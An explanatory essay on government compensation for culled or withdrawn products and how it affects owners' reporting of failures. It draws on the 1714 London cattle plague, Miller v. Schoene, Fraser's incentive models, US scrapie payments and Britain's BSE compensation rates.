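# Compensation for withdrawing risky products and its effect on the reporting of failures

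## What is compensation for withdrawal, and why do governments pay it?

Compensation for withdrawal is money that a government pays to the owner or maker of a dangerous product when it is withdrawn for safety reasons. The usual term in US law is indemnity. Withdrawal means taking a product out of sale or use, by choice or by order, and includes recall and destruction. Many long-running schemes cover farm animals, for which withdrawal means culling, or killing infected or exposed animals to stop a disease.

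Suppose a dairy farmer in England finds a cow lame and drooling, with blisters on her tongue. It could be foot-and-mouth disease. If the farmer reports it and the authorities declare the premises infected, Schedule 3 of the UK's *Animal Health Act 1981*, in its text of March 2006, requires them to kill every cow, sheep, goat and pig there, including healthy ones, with a few exceptions for places such as zoos and laboratories. The same schedule requires the government to pay the value of each animal just before it fell ill or, if it was healthy, just before slaughter. The payment covers the price of the herd, but the farmer still faces months with no milk to sell. The farmer may therefore be tempted to keep quiet, since the cow might recover or have a different illness, and the other animals look well enough to sell this week. A product's concealment value is what its owner can still get from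 it by hiding its failure, such as the price of those animals at market.

Compensation can affect three of the farmer's decisions. The first, made long before the blisters appeared, is how much to spend on prevention, such as quarantine for newly bought stock. This spending benefits the farmer less if someone else will cover the loss of the herd. The second, on the morning of the discovery, is whether and when to report the disease. A farmer who waits a week, hoping it is nothing, may report too late to protect the neighbours. The third comes when officials serve a safety order, a binding instruction to destroy, recall or stop using a product. The farmer can obey the order or contest it, and the sum on offer affects that choice too.

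Governments face a problem of hidden information, because farmers know the condition of their cows and inspectors cannot check every shed every day. According to a history of the *cattle plague of 1865*, a Mrs Nicholl, who kept a dairy in London, sent her cows to market or the slaughterhouse to cut her losses, and so spread the disease before anyone had diagnosed it. No law at the time required her or anyone else to report it. Paying owners who come forward is one remedy, but it creates moral hazard, where owners take less care because someone else bears part of the loss. The payment therefore has to encourage reporting without making owners careless.

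### Who gets the money, and for what

Paying a product's maker, rather than its owner, may reward the party whose choices caused the failure. A farmer owns the herd but did not design it, and the infection may have come from a nearby farm. A manufacturer chose the design, ran the tests and often learns of a fault before any customer does. An AI developer, the company that trains a model and controls access to it, is a maker in this sense.

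Most livestock schemes pay only when the government has acted. Each has a trigger, the fact or finding that permits a safety order or entitles someone to compensation. In the Australian state of Victoria, Agriculture Victoria's *Compensation in an emergency animal disease outbreak* limits payment to a list of declared exotic diseases. The owner qualifies if officials destroyed the animals or ordered their destruction, or if an inspector certifies that the animals had already died of the disease. A farmer who slaughters a sick herd on his own initiative has made a voluntary withdrawal and may have no claim, even if he acted responsibly.

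Most schemes do not pay for consequential loss, which is loss beyond the product itself, such as downtime, departed customers and trade bans. Agriculture Victoria excludes lost income, lost production and breach of contract. Animal Health Australia's *EADRA compensation and valuation*, which explains Australia's agreement on sharing the costs of an outbreak, states that the aim is to help owners restock. Owners may get a top-up if replacement animals have become more expensive by the time restocking begins, but they get nothing for lost access to markets.

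### Whether the state has to pay

Governments pay for three reasons. It seems unfair for a few people to bear a loss for everyone's safety, a statute may require payment, and officials want owners to report failures they could otherwise hide. The legal obligation is the easiest of these to check, and it varies a good deal with the kind of property.

American constitutional law often lets the state destroy dangerous property without paying for it. The standard case is *Miller v. Schoene*, which the US Supreme Court decided in February 1928. Cedar rust is a fungus that alternates between red cedars and apple trees. It ruins the apple's fruit and leaves but doesn't harm the cedar, and its spores spread at least two miles. Virginia had many millions of dollars invested in apple orchards and very little trade in cedar. Under its Cedar Rust Act, ten or more freeholders could ask the state entomologist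 to investigate. If he found that cedars within two miles of an orchard threatened it, he had to order their owner to destroy them. The owners in this case had many ornamental cedars. A Virginia court allowed them $100 for removing the trees, and they kept the felled timber, but they got nothing for the value of the standing trees or the fall in the price of their land.

Justice Harlan Fiske Stone, who wrote the Court's opinion, reasoned that Virginia could not avoid choosing between the cedars and the orchards, because doing nothing would have been a choice for the cedars. He concluded that a state in that position may destroy one class of property to save another that its legislature judges more valuable to the public, and he saw no need to decide whether the trees were a common-law nuisance. Fischel (2004) describes the cedars as otherwise harmless. The result is awkward for anyone who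 justifies compensation on grounds of fairness, because the owners had done nothing wrong and took a loss for the benefit of the apple growers. However, the Court decided only that Virginia could refuse to pay, and its opinion left the legislature free to be more generous.

Legislatures have often chosen to compensate livestock owners. Under the federal animal health statute, reproduced in govinfo's *Title 7—Agriculture*, the Secretary of Agriculture "shall compensate" the owner of any animal he requires to be destroyed under his powers of seizure and disposal. Compensation is based on fair market value, less anything the owner receives from elsewhere, and the owner gets nothing if their own violation of the rules led to the infection. A neighbouring section, on disease control programmes, uses the weaker "may pay". Under the plant protection chapter, also in *Title 7—Agriculture*, an owner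 who sues for the loss must show that the statute did not authorise the destruction. The cedar owners were in a similar position in 1928.

British law generally requires compensation. Under the *Animal Health Act 1981*, the minister "shall" pay for five named diseases or groups of diseases, and must pay for others on scales that ministers set with the Treasury's approval. The minister may withhold some or all of the compensation for an imported animal that, in the minister's judgment, was already diseased when it landed. Other countries give ministers more discretion. Under Ireland's *Animal Health and Welfare Act 2013*, for example, the minister "may" pay.

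Officials pay compensation when the law requires it, but legislators created that duty out of fairness or to encourage reporting. Agriculture Victoria says that compensation helps to encourage early reporting, and it may refuse to pay an owner who reported late or not at all.

### London, 1714

The practice of paying owners to come forward is at least three centuries old. In mid-July 1714, a cattle disease appeared at Islington, just outside London. Broad identifies it in *Cattle Plague in Eighteenth-Century England* as rinderpest, a virus with a death rate of up to 90 per cent in the English outbreaks. The government sent Thomas Bates, a surgeon to the royal household, and four justices of the peace. Three cow-keepers had already lost 220 of their 359 animals. Bates wrote in *A Brief Account of the Contagious Disease* that they were "very unwilling to own it", because nobody would buy their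 milk once the news was out.

Bates proposed that the government buy, kill and burn the three herds, or at least burn the sick cows. All other keepers were to separate any cow that refused her food and give notice at once. In return they should have "such satisfaction for complying with these Proposals" as the government thought fit. The stated purpose of the payment was therefore compliance, including prompt notice. The justices then offered every keeper in the county 40 shillings (£2) for each cow burnt within 24 hours of falling sick. For a cow that had been ill longer, or had died, they would pay only the value of her skin and horns. This is an early example of conditional payment, which is compensation that the government reduces or refuses if the owner reports late or neglects required precautions. Bates's own account and the Treasury's minutes give a flat rate of 40 shillings, while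 Broad gives half the animal's value, for a value of up to £4, which makes 40 shillings the maximum.

Despite the offer, some keepers planned to sell their cows at distant markets, and the justices had to post butchers near the fields to count the animals every morning and follow any that left. Other keepers reported nothing until they had lost several cows. To strengthen the incentive, the justices held out the hope of a share in a royal brief, which was a licence for a charitable collection. They kept a daily record of each keeper's conduct to decide who deserved a share.

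It is hard to say whether the 40 shillings brought out sick cows that would otherwise have stayed hidden. The justices thought it did. Hearfield's *The 1714 distemper outbreak* transcribes minutes in which they told the Treasury on 4 November that owners would not bring in their cattle without an assurance of the money. They also claimed that killing and deep burial had cut the toll to about 30 cows in ten days, and that deaths rose to some 250 a week after mid-October, when the government had them try medicines instead. But they were defending their own method, and the numbers stayed high after the killing resumed, with 430 cows killed and buried in the week to 20 November. That count could mean that the disease was spreading, or that the money was drawing out cows that keepers would otherwise have sold.

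In an order of 6 December, among the Treasury papers at British History Online, the Privy Council ended the bounty for cows dying after 8 December, on the grounds that the cost would become excessive and the payments had not had the hoped-for effect. By about Christmas the disease had gone. Bates credited the justices' diligence, the laxative effect of autumn grass, and the keepers, who had learned from bitter experience to split up their herds and give up sick animals early. Vallat (2006), in *Le chirurgien Thomas Bates et les vaches malades*, suspects that the halt in trade around London may have contributed most to ending the disease. Vallat nonetheless regards the promise of payment as nearly unique for its century. In France, an official in Dauphiné considered slaughter with full compensation in October 1714 but had to drop the idea at once.

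### How much each reason calls for

Bates's careful figures show that different reasons for paying can justify very different amounts. A cow near London cost her keeper about £6, but Bates put the real loss at £10 after counting grain contracts, rent on idle ground and servants' wages. Fairness would require £10 if it means leaving the keeper no worse off, but possibly far less if it means paying for what the state took, because a cow with rinderpest was worth little more than her hide. The state had no legal duty to pay, and the money was a bounty from the King's civil list. Under the cattle plague clause of the 1981 Act, the keeper of the same cow would receive half her healthy value, or £3.

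The keepers got much less than they lost. The scheme cost £6,774, the charitable collection brought in another £6,278 after expenses, and 5,418 cows and bulls died. If each animal was worth £10, the two sums together covered at most a quarter of the loss.

No single payment would have been right for getting keepers to report sick cows, because they stood to lose such different amounts by reporting. A keeper who has lost half his herd, and whose whole parish knows it, would have no milk trade left to protect. His sick cow will very probably die, so 40 shillings (£2) would be ample reason to hand her over. If his neighbour has a hundred cows and one stopped eating this morning, reporting her would bring him the same £2 but lose him his customers for the milk of the other ninety-nine, and even £10 might not persuade him.

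The timing of a payment can matter as much as its size. Under the general rule for poultry in the 2006 text of the UK schedule, owners receive the full value of slaughtered birds that were not diseased and nothing for those that were. This makes some sense as an inducement to report, since every day of delay leaves fewer healthy birds to pay for, though it looks harsh as compensation for a ruined farmer.

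The aims of fairness and rapid reporting conflicted openly in the next great English outbreak, from 1745 to 1758, when the government revived the rules of 1714. Broad says the compensation was meant both to relieve farmers' losses and to encourage rapid reporting. To qualify, owners again had to kill a sick animal within 24 hours. Many waited instead to see if it would recover, and when it did not, magistrates and inspectors commonly went along with false dates on the paperwork so that the farmer would get something. This was humane, but it gave his neighbours good reason to think that they could wait too.

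## How does a payment change the decision to report?

The London cow-keepers of 1714 compared the bounty for a sick cow with what she might fetch at a distant market before anyone noticed she was sick. Fraser (2016), in *Compensation Payments and Animal Disease*, put the same comparison into a small model of a modern livestock farm and added an earlier decision about whether to pay for precautions. If disease breaks out anyway, the farmer then decides whether to report it.

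The model has eight quantities. Amounts of money are percentages of the healthy herd's value, which makes that value 100.

| Symbol | Meaning | Fraser's base value |
|---|---|---|
| M | Value of the herd if it stays healthy | 100 |
| D | Payment to a farmer who reports an outbreak | 46 |
| S | Concealment value: the price of a quick sale | 50 |
| r | Chance that a farmer who hides the disease gets away with it | 0.9 |
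| t | Fine for hiding, as a multiple of the payment | 1 |
| B | Cost of prevention | 10 |
| q | Chance of no outbreak without prevention | 0.55 |
| p | Chance of no outbreak with prevention | 0.75 |

Fraser chose most of these numbers for illustration, so his results show how the quantities work against each other rather than what a ministry should pay.

### The lowest payment that brings a report

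Suppose disease has broken out. A farmer who reports it receives D. A farmer who hides it sells the animals quickly for S, and in the model he keeps that money even if inspectors catch him. They do catch him with probability 1 − r, and he then pays a fine of t times D. Hiding therefore brings him, on average, S − (1 − r)tD. Reporting pays better if D is larger than that, and collecting the D terms on one side gives the reporting condition:

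D > S / (1 + (1 − r)t)

With the base values, the right-hand side is 50 / 1.1, or about 45.5. A risk-neutral farmer, who cares only about his average income, will report for any payment above that.

The figure is lower than the quick-sale price of 50. Hennessy and Wolf (2018), in *Asymmetric Information, Externalities and Incentives in Animal Disease Prevention and Control*, first published online in 2015, suggested that the payment must at least match what the farmer could get by quietly selling the sick animals. In Fraser's analysis, the government can pay about 4.5 less because the quiet sale carries a one-in-ten risk of a fine.

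### The highest payment that leaves prevention worthwhile

Prevention raises the chance of escaping an outbreak from q to p. Each outbreak it averts saves a farmer who would have reported it the difference between a healthy herd and the payment, M − D. He gains from prevention only if the expected saving exceeds the cost, which is the prevention condition:

(p − q)(M − D) > B

With the base values, the condition becomes 0.2 × (100 − D) > 10, so D must be below 50. Precautions that cost 10 and have a one-in-five chance of averting an outbreak are worth buying only if an outbreak would cost the farmer more than 50.

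For a risk-neutral farmer, the payment has to lie between about 45.5 and 50. A higher payment encourages reporting because the farmer gains more by reporting disease than by hiding it. But it also weakens the incentive to prevent disease, because it narrows the gap between what he gets for a healthy herd and for a reported sick one. At the full market value that British law requires for foot-and-mouth, that gap closes completely, and Fraser concludes that the rule is "almost certainly destructive" of any incentive to invest voluntarily in prevention.

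Fraser's results agree with these formulas, but the differences are very small. At a payment of 46, he calculates that a farmer who takes precautions has an average income of 76.50 if he would report an outbreak and 76.35 if he would hide it. Without precautions, the averages are 75.70 and 75.43. A farmer who slightly misjudged his chances of getting caught could easily choose differently.

### What moves the range

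The next table compares the two formulas with the ranges Fraser gives for a moderately cautious farmer (risk aversion of 0.5 on his scale). The middle column is calculated from his model.

| Change from the base values | Range for a risk-neutral farmer | Fraser's range for a cautious farmer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 to 50 | 45.2 to 50.5 |
| Prevention costs 8 | 45.5 to 60 | 45.2 to 60.3 |
| Prevention costs 12 | None | None |
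| Quick sale brings 45 | 40.9 to 50 | 40.7 to 50.5 |
| Quick sale brings 55 | 50 exactly | 49.6 to 50.5 |
| Chance of getting caught is 15% | 43.5 to 50 | 43.1 to 50.5 |
| Chance of getting caught is 5% | 47.6 to 50 | 47.4 to 50.5 |

The range depends most on the cost of prevention. Cutting that cost by a fifth triples the width of the range, while raising it by a fifth eliminates the range because the ceiling drops to 40 and the floor stays at 45.5.

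Caution makes a small difference in these examples. A cautious farmer will accept a lower average income if it is steadier. The payment for reporting is certain, while hiding is a gamble, so he will report for slightly less. Prevention also steadies his income in the base case, so he will keep paying for it at a slightly higher D.

Where disease is common, prevention makes a farmer's income less predictable instead of more. If precautions raise the chance of escaping an outbreak from 25 to 45 per cent, the farmer goes from being fairly sure of an outbreak to having a nearly even chance of one. A risk-neutral farmer doesn't mind this, so the range of payments that would persuade him both to take precautions and to report is unchanged. But Fraser finds no payment that would persuade the moderately cautious farmer to do both. For a less cautious one, with a risk aversion of 0.2, the range is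 45.3 to 47.8. Fraser's remedy is to subsidise prevention in the worst-affected regions.

Part of this result comes from an error in how Fraser calculates the variance of income. He subtracts the cost of prevention from the average but not from the individual outcomes he compares with it, which inflates the variance of both options with prevention by 100, the square of B. Subtracting the cost from both raises the moderately cautious farmer's ceiling in the base case from 50.5 to about 52. In the high-risk region, he still has a narrow range, with a ceiling of about 46.7. The argument for a subsidy is weaker than Fraser's figures imply, but the corrected figures still support one.

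The same error in the variance carries over into Fraser's later paper, *Compensation payments, animal disease and incentivising on-farm biosecurity* (2018), in which precautions on one farm also protect its neighbours. The paper keeps the high-risk region and a payment of 46, and calculates how many neighbours must take precautions before a given farmer will do so too. If the whole neighbourhood's precautions can add up to 25 percentage points to his chance of escaping an outbreak, the moderately cautious farmer joins once 21 per cent of his neighbours have acted, and a very cautious one, with a risk aversion of 0.8, joins once 44 per cent have. With the variance corrected, the first farmer takes precautions even if no neighbour does, and the second does so once about one in eight have.

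A more basic reason to be careful with the neighbour effect is that, in Fraser's later model, protection from neighbours adds to the protection from a farmer's own precautions and never replaces it. The neighbours' efforts therefore do not change the average return on his own precautions. They affect his choice through risk. In the high-risk region, his own precautions make his income less predictable, but this effect weakens as more neighbours act. The model leaves out the farmer who thinks that his neighbours' precautions make his own unnecessary, and he is the one a ministry would most worry about.

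### Whether one payment can do both jobs

Fraser wrote his first paper to answer economists who thought that a single payment could not steer both decisions. He quotes Hennessy and Wolf as concluding that "a simple one-size-fits-all indemnity payment could not deal with both problems". They had drawn on a more mathematical conference paper by Gramig, Horan and Wolf, *Livestock Disease Indemnity Design When Moral Hazard is Followed by Adverse Selection* (2008), which became a journal article the following year. As the title indicates, the farmer first takes precautions that the government cannot see, which creates moral hazard. Later he knows whether his herd is infected and the government does not, which the three economists class as adverse selection.

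Gramig and colleagues use a fine to get farmers to report disease and a payment to encourage them to prevent it. A farmer's temptation to hide an infection depends on how much of the herd is infected and how careful the farmer has been. The government can't observe either in advance, so it sets a single fine large enough for the worst case. Once a farmer has reported and officials have tested the herd, they know what share of it is infected. A high share suggests poor precautions, so the government should pay less than it would if it could observe the precautions directly. The exception is a disease as contagious as foot-and-mouth, which can spread through a carefully run farm, so officials can infer little about the farmer's care from the infected share.

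They also explain that full government compensation, including for lost business, fails because it would leave a farmer with an infected herd better off than a neighbour with a healthy herd who had paid for precautions. When one payment serves both purposes, they write, "the incentives for each individual private action are not clear".

Of the three differences that account for most of the disagreement, the most important is that Fraser's model already contains a fine. He describes the payment as a single mechanism because he holds the fine fixed, but his result depends on the fine. Without it (t = 0), the floor rises to S = 50, which is also the ceiling, so the range disappears. Tripling the fine (t = 3) lowers the floor to about 38.5 and leaves the ceiling unchanged, making the range two and a half times as wide. Both results are calculated from Fraser's model, and they support the case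 for a second instrument better than his own conclusion does.

Fraser also treats prevention as all-or-nothing, so any payment below 50 leaves precautions fully in place. In Gramig and colleagues' model, every increase in the payment reduces precautions a little. Fraser accepts that the all-or-nothing assumption is less realistic. Muhammad and Jones (2008) give a simple rule for the size of the reduction in *The impact of federal indemnification on livestock biosecurity*. If the state covers a share δ of the damage, the farmer stops spending on prevention when another £1 would avert less than £1 / (1 − δ) of damage. The last pound spent must therefore avert £2 of damage at half cover and £10 at nine-tenths cover.

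The third difference is that Fraser's range is for one farmer whose circumstances the government knows. If another farmer could get 60 from a quick sale, his floor would be 54.5, which is above the ceiling of 50 for both farmers. No single rate could then get both to report and keep both careful. Fraser has shown that a payment backed by a fine can guide both decisions on a given farm, but a ministry setting one rate for a whole country is much closer to the situation Hennessy and Wolf had in mind.

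### Fines, and what they cannot replace

The general theory of self-reporting explains why a fine can encourage reports without weakening prevention. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) considers people who have done harm and can either report it and pay a smaller but certain penalty, or keep quiet and risk a larger one. They report if the certain penalty is no more than the expected penalty for keeping quiet. Suppose the fine is £1,000 and the authority catches one offender in ten. The expected penalty is £100, so the authority can charge £100 to anyone who reports. A risk-neutral offender still expects to pay the same amount for causing harm, so deterrence doesn't change. The authority saves money because it no longer has to investigate the people who report. The argument also applies to accidents, such as chemical spills, if the firm had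 some choice over its precautions.

Livestock schemes could not easily rely on a lighter penalty for reporting and no payment, because a farmer who reports also gives up the quick sale, worth S. Kaplow and Shavell's offenders lose only the penalty when they report. Without a payment, the expected fine would have to exceed all of S. At a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, a risk-neutral farmer in Fraser's model would report only if the fine were more than 500, five times the value of his healthy herd. Kaplow and Shavell limit fines to what the offender owns, and few farmers could pay that much. Compensation is therefore most useful where hiding is profitable and inspectors rarely find out, because no collectable fine would be large enough.

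### Losses that the payment leaves out

Fraser's model leaves out consequential loss, such as lost production and customers, which most schemes don't cover. Suppose that reporting costs the farmer a further amount, L, which he avoids by hiding. He now receives D − L for reporting, and the two conditions become:

D > (S + L) / (1 + (1 − r)t)

(p − q)(M − D + L) > B

If L is 10, the range moves from 45.5–50 to about 54.5–60. (This is also arithmetic on Fraser's model.) The floor rises because reporting costs the farmer more, and the ceiling rises because an outbreak does too, which gives the farmer a better reason to prevent one.

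With an L between 50 and 60, paying the full market value of 100 satisfies both conditions, because the farmer reports and still finds precautions worth their cost. Fraser's criticism of the British rule therefore depends heavily on leaving L out. Muhammad and Jones similarly find that if poor precautions also damage a farm's reputation and the price of its animals, compensation has less effect on prevention, and a farmer may even take more care than he would with neither the compensation nor the added losses. Hennessy (2005), in *Behavioral Incentives, Equilibrium Endemic Disease, and Health Management Policy for Farmed Animals*, argues that even the nuisance of dealing with a veterinary bureaucracy can be useful, since it encourages precautions.

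But once these losses, L, exceed 60, even the full value of the herd is too little to bring a report. The government could pay more than the animals are worth, but that could encourage false reports. In the workshop slides *Culling and Indemnities in Management of Infectious Animal Disease*, Hennessy (2016) considers a farmer whose bad test result will keep costing him money in later years. Citing work by Glenn Sheriff and Daniel Osgood, he warns that the payment might have to be so high that owners would report healthy herds. Owners with small consequential losses would be the most tempted.

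### Paying owners to look

Fraser assumes that a farmer always knows when his herd is infected. But he may have to test for a slow disease such as bovine tuberculosis, and a farmer who would rather not know can choose not to test.

Bicknell, Wilen and Howitt (1999), in *Public policy and private incentives for livestock disease control*, modelled a cattle farm in a part of New Zealand's South Island where wild possums carry the disease. The farmer in the model chooses how many cattle to sell and how many possums to kill each year. Under the rules of the time, he had to test the herd annually and received 85 per cent of the market price for each animal that failed. When the model removed the compensation but kept the compulsory test, leaving him with the salvage value of his animals, he took more care. He killed 3.6 per cent of the possums on his land each year instead of 2.2 per cent, and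 the infected share of the herd fell from 1.11 to 1.02 per cent. The value of an infected animal to him fell from about $200 to a liability of about $50.

When the farmer could decide whether to test, ending compensation had the opposite effect. He tested less, and infection was higher on average. The paper gives no figures for this result, so the size of the effect is unknown. Still, it means that the same cut in compensation can reduce disease or increase it, depending on whether the authorities can enforce testing.

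Farmers avoid the test partly because of false alarms. In the field trial that Bicknell and colleagues used, the test detected 66 per cent of infected animals but also flagged 2 per cent of healthy ones. When only about one animal in a hundred is infected, most of the flagged animals are healthy. The share was three-quarters in the model, though post-mortems in the region suggested that the true share was no more than half. As the disease becomes rarer, a farmer loses more healthy animals for each infected one he finds. Compensation for flagged animals therefore covers the healthy cattle he loses by testing as well as the infected ones.

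A higher payment can increase the number of reports in two ways, according to Muhammad and Jones. It gives farmers more reason to identify the sick animals they already own, which is its purpose. It also gives them less reason to prevent disease, so there are more sick animals to report. A ministry that raised its rate and saw more reports could not tell from the count alone which had happened, and field studies of livestock payments have the same problem.

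### Why early reports are harder to buy

The reporting condition assumes that the farmer knows he has an outbreak. But the farmer who matters most for stopping an epidemic sees only one cow eating poorly, and she may have nothing worse than a sore mouth. Hennessy argues that penalties work poorly for reporting partly because a disease may be hard to detect, so the farmer may only suspect it. If other farms have cases at about the same time, it is also hard to show who should have reported first.

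A farmer should take a sign of disease more seriously when the disease is already common. Hennessy shows this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. Suppose the sign appears in 90 per cent of infected herds and 10 per cent of healthy ones. If one herd in a hundred has the disease, then out of 1,000 herds, 9 infected herds and 99 healthy ones will show the sign. A herd that shows it therefore has a 9 in 108 chance of being infected, or about 8 per cent. If one herd in five has the disease, the chance is 69 per cent. The first farm in an outbreak therefore has the weakest evidence, although its report would be the most useful to everyone else.

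This rough extension of Fraser's example uses invented numbers for the false alarm. Suppose a false alarm costs the farmer 2, in cancelled sales and a week of movement restrictions, and he will know for certain whether the disease is present if he waits a few days. At an 8 per cent chance of disease, there are about 11 false alarms for every real case, and together they cost him about 22. Prompt reporting therefore pays only if it brings him at least 22 more than waiting would in the one real case.

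If a late report earns the same payment as an early one, a person gains nothing extra by reporting promptly and does better to wait. A higher payment does not change this, because it raises the reward for both. The English farmers who waited and then gave false dates in the 1740s and 1750s were in this position.

If the government pays nothing for late reports, a farmer who waits and finds disease can still sell the herd quickly, which brings him 50 minus the expected fine. To beat that by 22, the payment for an early report would have to be about 65.5, far above the ceiling of 50 at which he stops taking precautions. During a known epidemic, when the same sign means a 69 per cent chance of disease, a payment of about 46.3 would be enough. So a rate that is high enough to prompt early reports during an epidemic may be too low to prompt one from the farm where it starts.

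The calculation omits the losses that waiting often causes. Animals may die in the meantime, leaving fewer to sell or claim for, which would lead some farmers to report sooner. But a cow may recover on her own, which could spare her owner from reporting at all, even if she did have the disease.

Reducing the cost of a false alarm works better here than raising the payment. If a free vet visit and a same-day test cut that cost from 2 to 0.2, the payment needed for an early report on the first farm would fall from 65.5 to about 47.5, which is low enough that the farmer would also take precautions.

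## Did higher payments bring more or earlier reports of livestock disease?

Economists have often modeled how payments affect reporting, but they have rarely tested those models against what farmers did when a payment changed. The longest test concerns scrapie, a fatal disease of the nervous system in sheep and goats. An infected ewe looks healthy for months or years before she starts behaving oddly and rubbing against posts, and her owner may well send her to slaughter with the others. From 1952 to 1992, the US government tried to eradicate scrapie by paying for infected sheep, and it changed the payment several times. *Animal disease incidence and indemnity eradication programs* (Kuchler and Hamm, 2000) uses this record to estimate how closely the number of confirmed cases tracked the payment.

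### Scrapie in American sheep

The payment began at $75 for a registered sheep and $25 for an ordinary one, and rose to $90 and $40 in fiscal year 1976. From fiscal year 1979, owners received two-thirds of an animal's appraised value, up to $300 for a registered sheep.

A farmer compares such a payment with what the ewe is worth to him in the flock or at the slaughterhouse. No consistent series of ewe prices exists, so Kuchler and Hamm used the price of slaughter lambs, which are what a breeding ewe produces. They divided the maximum payment by the lamb price to get a relative payment, P, and fitted an equation of this form to the annual number of confirmed cases, Q:

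ln Qₜ = constant + b ln Pₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ) ln Qₜ₋₁

Farmers in the model expect last year's relative payment to continue. Each year they close a share λ of the gap between actual and intended reports. Because the equation uses logarithms, b is an elasticity, the percentage change in cases that follows a 1 per cent change in the relative payment. Dividing b by λ gives the change once farmers have fully adjusted.

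The estimate of λ was 0.52, so farmers made about half of the adjustment within a year. The estimated response to payments varied with how much a farmer lost by reporting. In years when the policy was milder, officials culled the infected sheep's maternal bloodline and kept the rest of the flock under surveillance for 42 months. A 1 per cent rise in the relative payment then brought 1.75 per cent more cases in the first year and 3.39 per cent more in the long run. From 1957 to 1964 and from 1976 to 1982, a farmer with one confirmed case lost his whole flock, and if he had bought the infected sheep, the seller lost his flock too. The response in those years was slightly weaker, at 1.55 and 2.99 per cent, though the difference was not quite statistically significant.

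The raw figures show the same pattern. The relative payment and the number of confirmed cases both drifted down from 1962 to 1977. After the maximum payment rose from $90 to $300, confirmed cases increased for more than a decade.

The main weakness is that the equation has no measure of how much scrapie there was. It includes only the relative payment, the culling rule and the previous year's cases, so if the disease spread in the 1980s for some other reason, the higher payment would appear to have caused the extra cases. Kuchler and Hamm reply that the equation accounts for 81 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of cases and leaves errors that look random, but some of that fit comes from using last year's count to predict this year's. They also found that the relative payment drifts over time instead of returning to a stable level. Two drifting series can look related by chance. Random-looking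 errors make that less likely, but Kuchler and Hamm report no direct test for it.

The size of the effect is also doubtful, so the estimates are better evidence that the payment mattered than of how much it mattered. With lamb prices steady, an eventual elasticity of 2.99 implies that raising the payment from $90 to $300 would multiply cases by about 37. Yet the annual count never passed 120, and an earlier study that Kuchler and Hamm cite covers 1,117 reported cases from 1947 to 1992, or about 24 a year. With so few cases, a handful of flocks could shift the annual total. The $300 was also a maximum, which owners received only for sheep worth at least $450.

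The evidence from 1993 is harder to dismiss. The government was replacing the scheme with voluntary certification of scrapie-free flocks, and it offered the old payment one last time. Confirmed cases that year were more than double those of the year before or the years after. A disease that takes months or years to develop could hardly have doubled and then halved so quickly, so farmers must have searched harder or given up animals they would otherwise have kept or sold. The new certification scheme may have prompted some of the searching, but the peak is also rare evidence about the timing of reports, because a deadline, unlike a higher rate, removes the reward for waiting.

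### BSE in Britain

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is related to scrapie and also develops slowly. Scientists identified it in Great Britain in 1986. According to the European Environment Agency, the authorities recorded about 1,200 clinical cases in 1987 and the first half of 1988, before any law required reporting. Owners sold most of those cows for human food. People therefore reported some cases without payment, probably because a report did not stop the owner from selling the cow.

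That changed on 8 August 1988, when the government began compulsory slaughter. Baroness Trumpington, an agriculture minister, set out the rates in the House of Lords, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament. If tests confirmed BSE, the owner received half the cow's market value, up to 62.5 per cent of the average market price. From 14 February 1990, the owner received the cow's full market value or the average price, whichever was lower. Another minister, David Maclean, had told the Commons in January that owners already received full compensation for suspect cows that turned out not to have BSE (Hansard, 1990).

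The old rates therefore paid farmers more, on average, for doubtful cases than for obvious ones. Suppose a healthy cow is worth 100 and her owner thinks there is a 10% chance that she has BSE. Leaving aside the ceilings, he could expect an average of 95 for reporting her under the old rates and 100 under the new ones. If he thought the chance was 90%, he could expect 55 under the old rates and 100 under the new ones. The change gave farmers much more reason to report a plainly ill cow, but only slightly more reason to report one at the first odd sign.

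It is hard to tell how many extra reports the money brought in, because the epidemic was growing at the same time. In January 1990, Maclean defended the half rate as fair for an animal that was dying and therefore worthless. Five weeks later, his government abandoned it. He explained, again in Hansard, that the disease was affecting the farming industry more and that it was right to review the payment as cases continued to rise. So the rise in cases helped to cause the higher payment, and a comparison of reports before and after would show an increase even if the money had no effect.

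MPs were already arguing about this three weeks after the change. According to Hansard, an opposition MP, Mr Boyes, said on 8 March that a "staggering increase" in reported cows showed that the government should have paid in full from the start. John Gummer, the agriculture minister, answered that cases had been rising before his announcement and would keep rising, because the cows had eaten contaminated feed long before. Another MP, David Clark, pointed out that farmers were now reporting more than 460 cases a week, when the government's advisory committee had expected a peak of 350 to 400. Clark's comparison doesn't settle whether higher payments increased reporting, since the committee could have underestimated the epidemic.

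The later course of the epidemic supports Gummer on the main trend. *Evidence for more cost-effective surveillance options for bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE) and scrapie in Great Britain* puts the peak in 1992, at about 37,000 cases, or some 710 a week. If the higher payment had mainly led farmers to report sick cows they would otherwise have hidden, reports should have jumped in the spring of 1990 and then levelled off. The long rise to 1992 looks much more like cows falling ill from earlier infections. The payment could still have caused a smaller jump within that rise. Measuring it would require weekly counts from before and after 14 February and, ideally, a group of farmers who stayed on the old rate, but there was no such group because the new rate applied to every confirmed case from the same day.

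Full payment from the start would have been cheap. Lord Lucas, answering for the government in Hansard (1996), estimated that it would have cost about £3.5 million more up to February 1990. Any extra reports would have added to that cost.

### The cases that nobody reported

The public inquiry into BSE, which reported in 2000, did not conclude that the half rate had kept large numbers of cases hidden. Donnelly, Ferguson and colleagues (2002), in *Implications of BSE infection screening data for the scale of the British BSE epidemic*, later estimated past infections from confirmed cases and tests on apparently healthy cattle. They concluded that two to four times as many animals had been infected as earlier estimates suggested, and that the authorities had missed a substantial share of clinical cases. The reasons those cases were missed may have had little to do with money.

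innovations-report's *New Study Finds Evidence That Bse Cases Were Missed* describes two possible explanations for the missed cases. Farmers may have failed to report cows with clear signs of BSE, or they may have sent infected cows to slaughter before clear signs appeared, for example because their milk yield had dropped. Early slaughter fitted the test results best. Under that explanation, 1.9 million cattle were infected, and 1.6 million of them were slaughtered for food before they showed signs of the disease. *Assessment of the risk posed by bovine spongiform encephalopathy in cattle in Great Britain* (Ferguson and Donnelly, 2003) likewise attributes missed cases to extra deaths among cattle close to the onset of the disease.

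A farmer who culls a poor milker without suspecting BSE is not hiding anything, and no payment for confirmed cases would change his decision. But a farmer who does suspect BSE would cull the cow in the same way, and the test results don't show which farmers suspected the disease. The estimates cover the whole epidemic, including its peak two years after the government began paying full market value, so even full payment evidently did not get every infected cow reported to the ministry.

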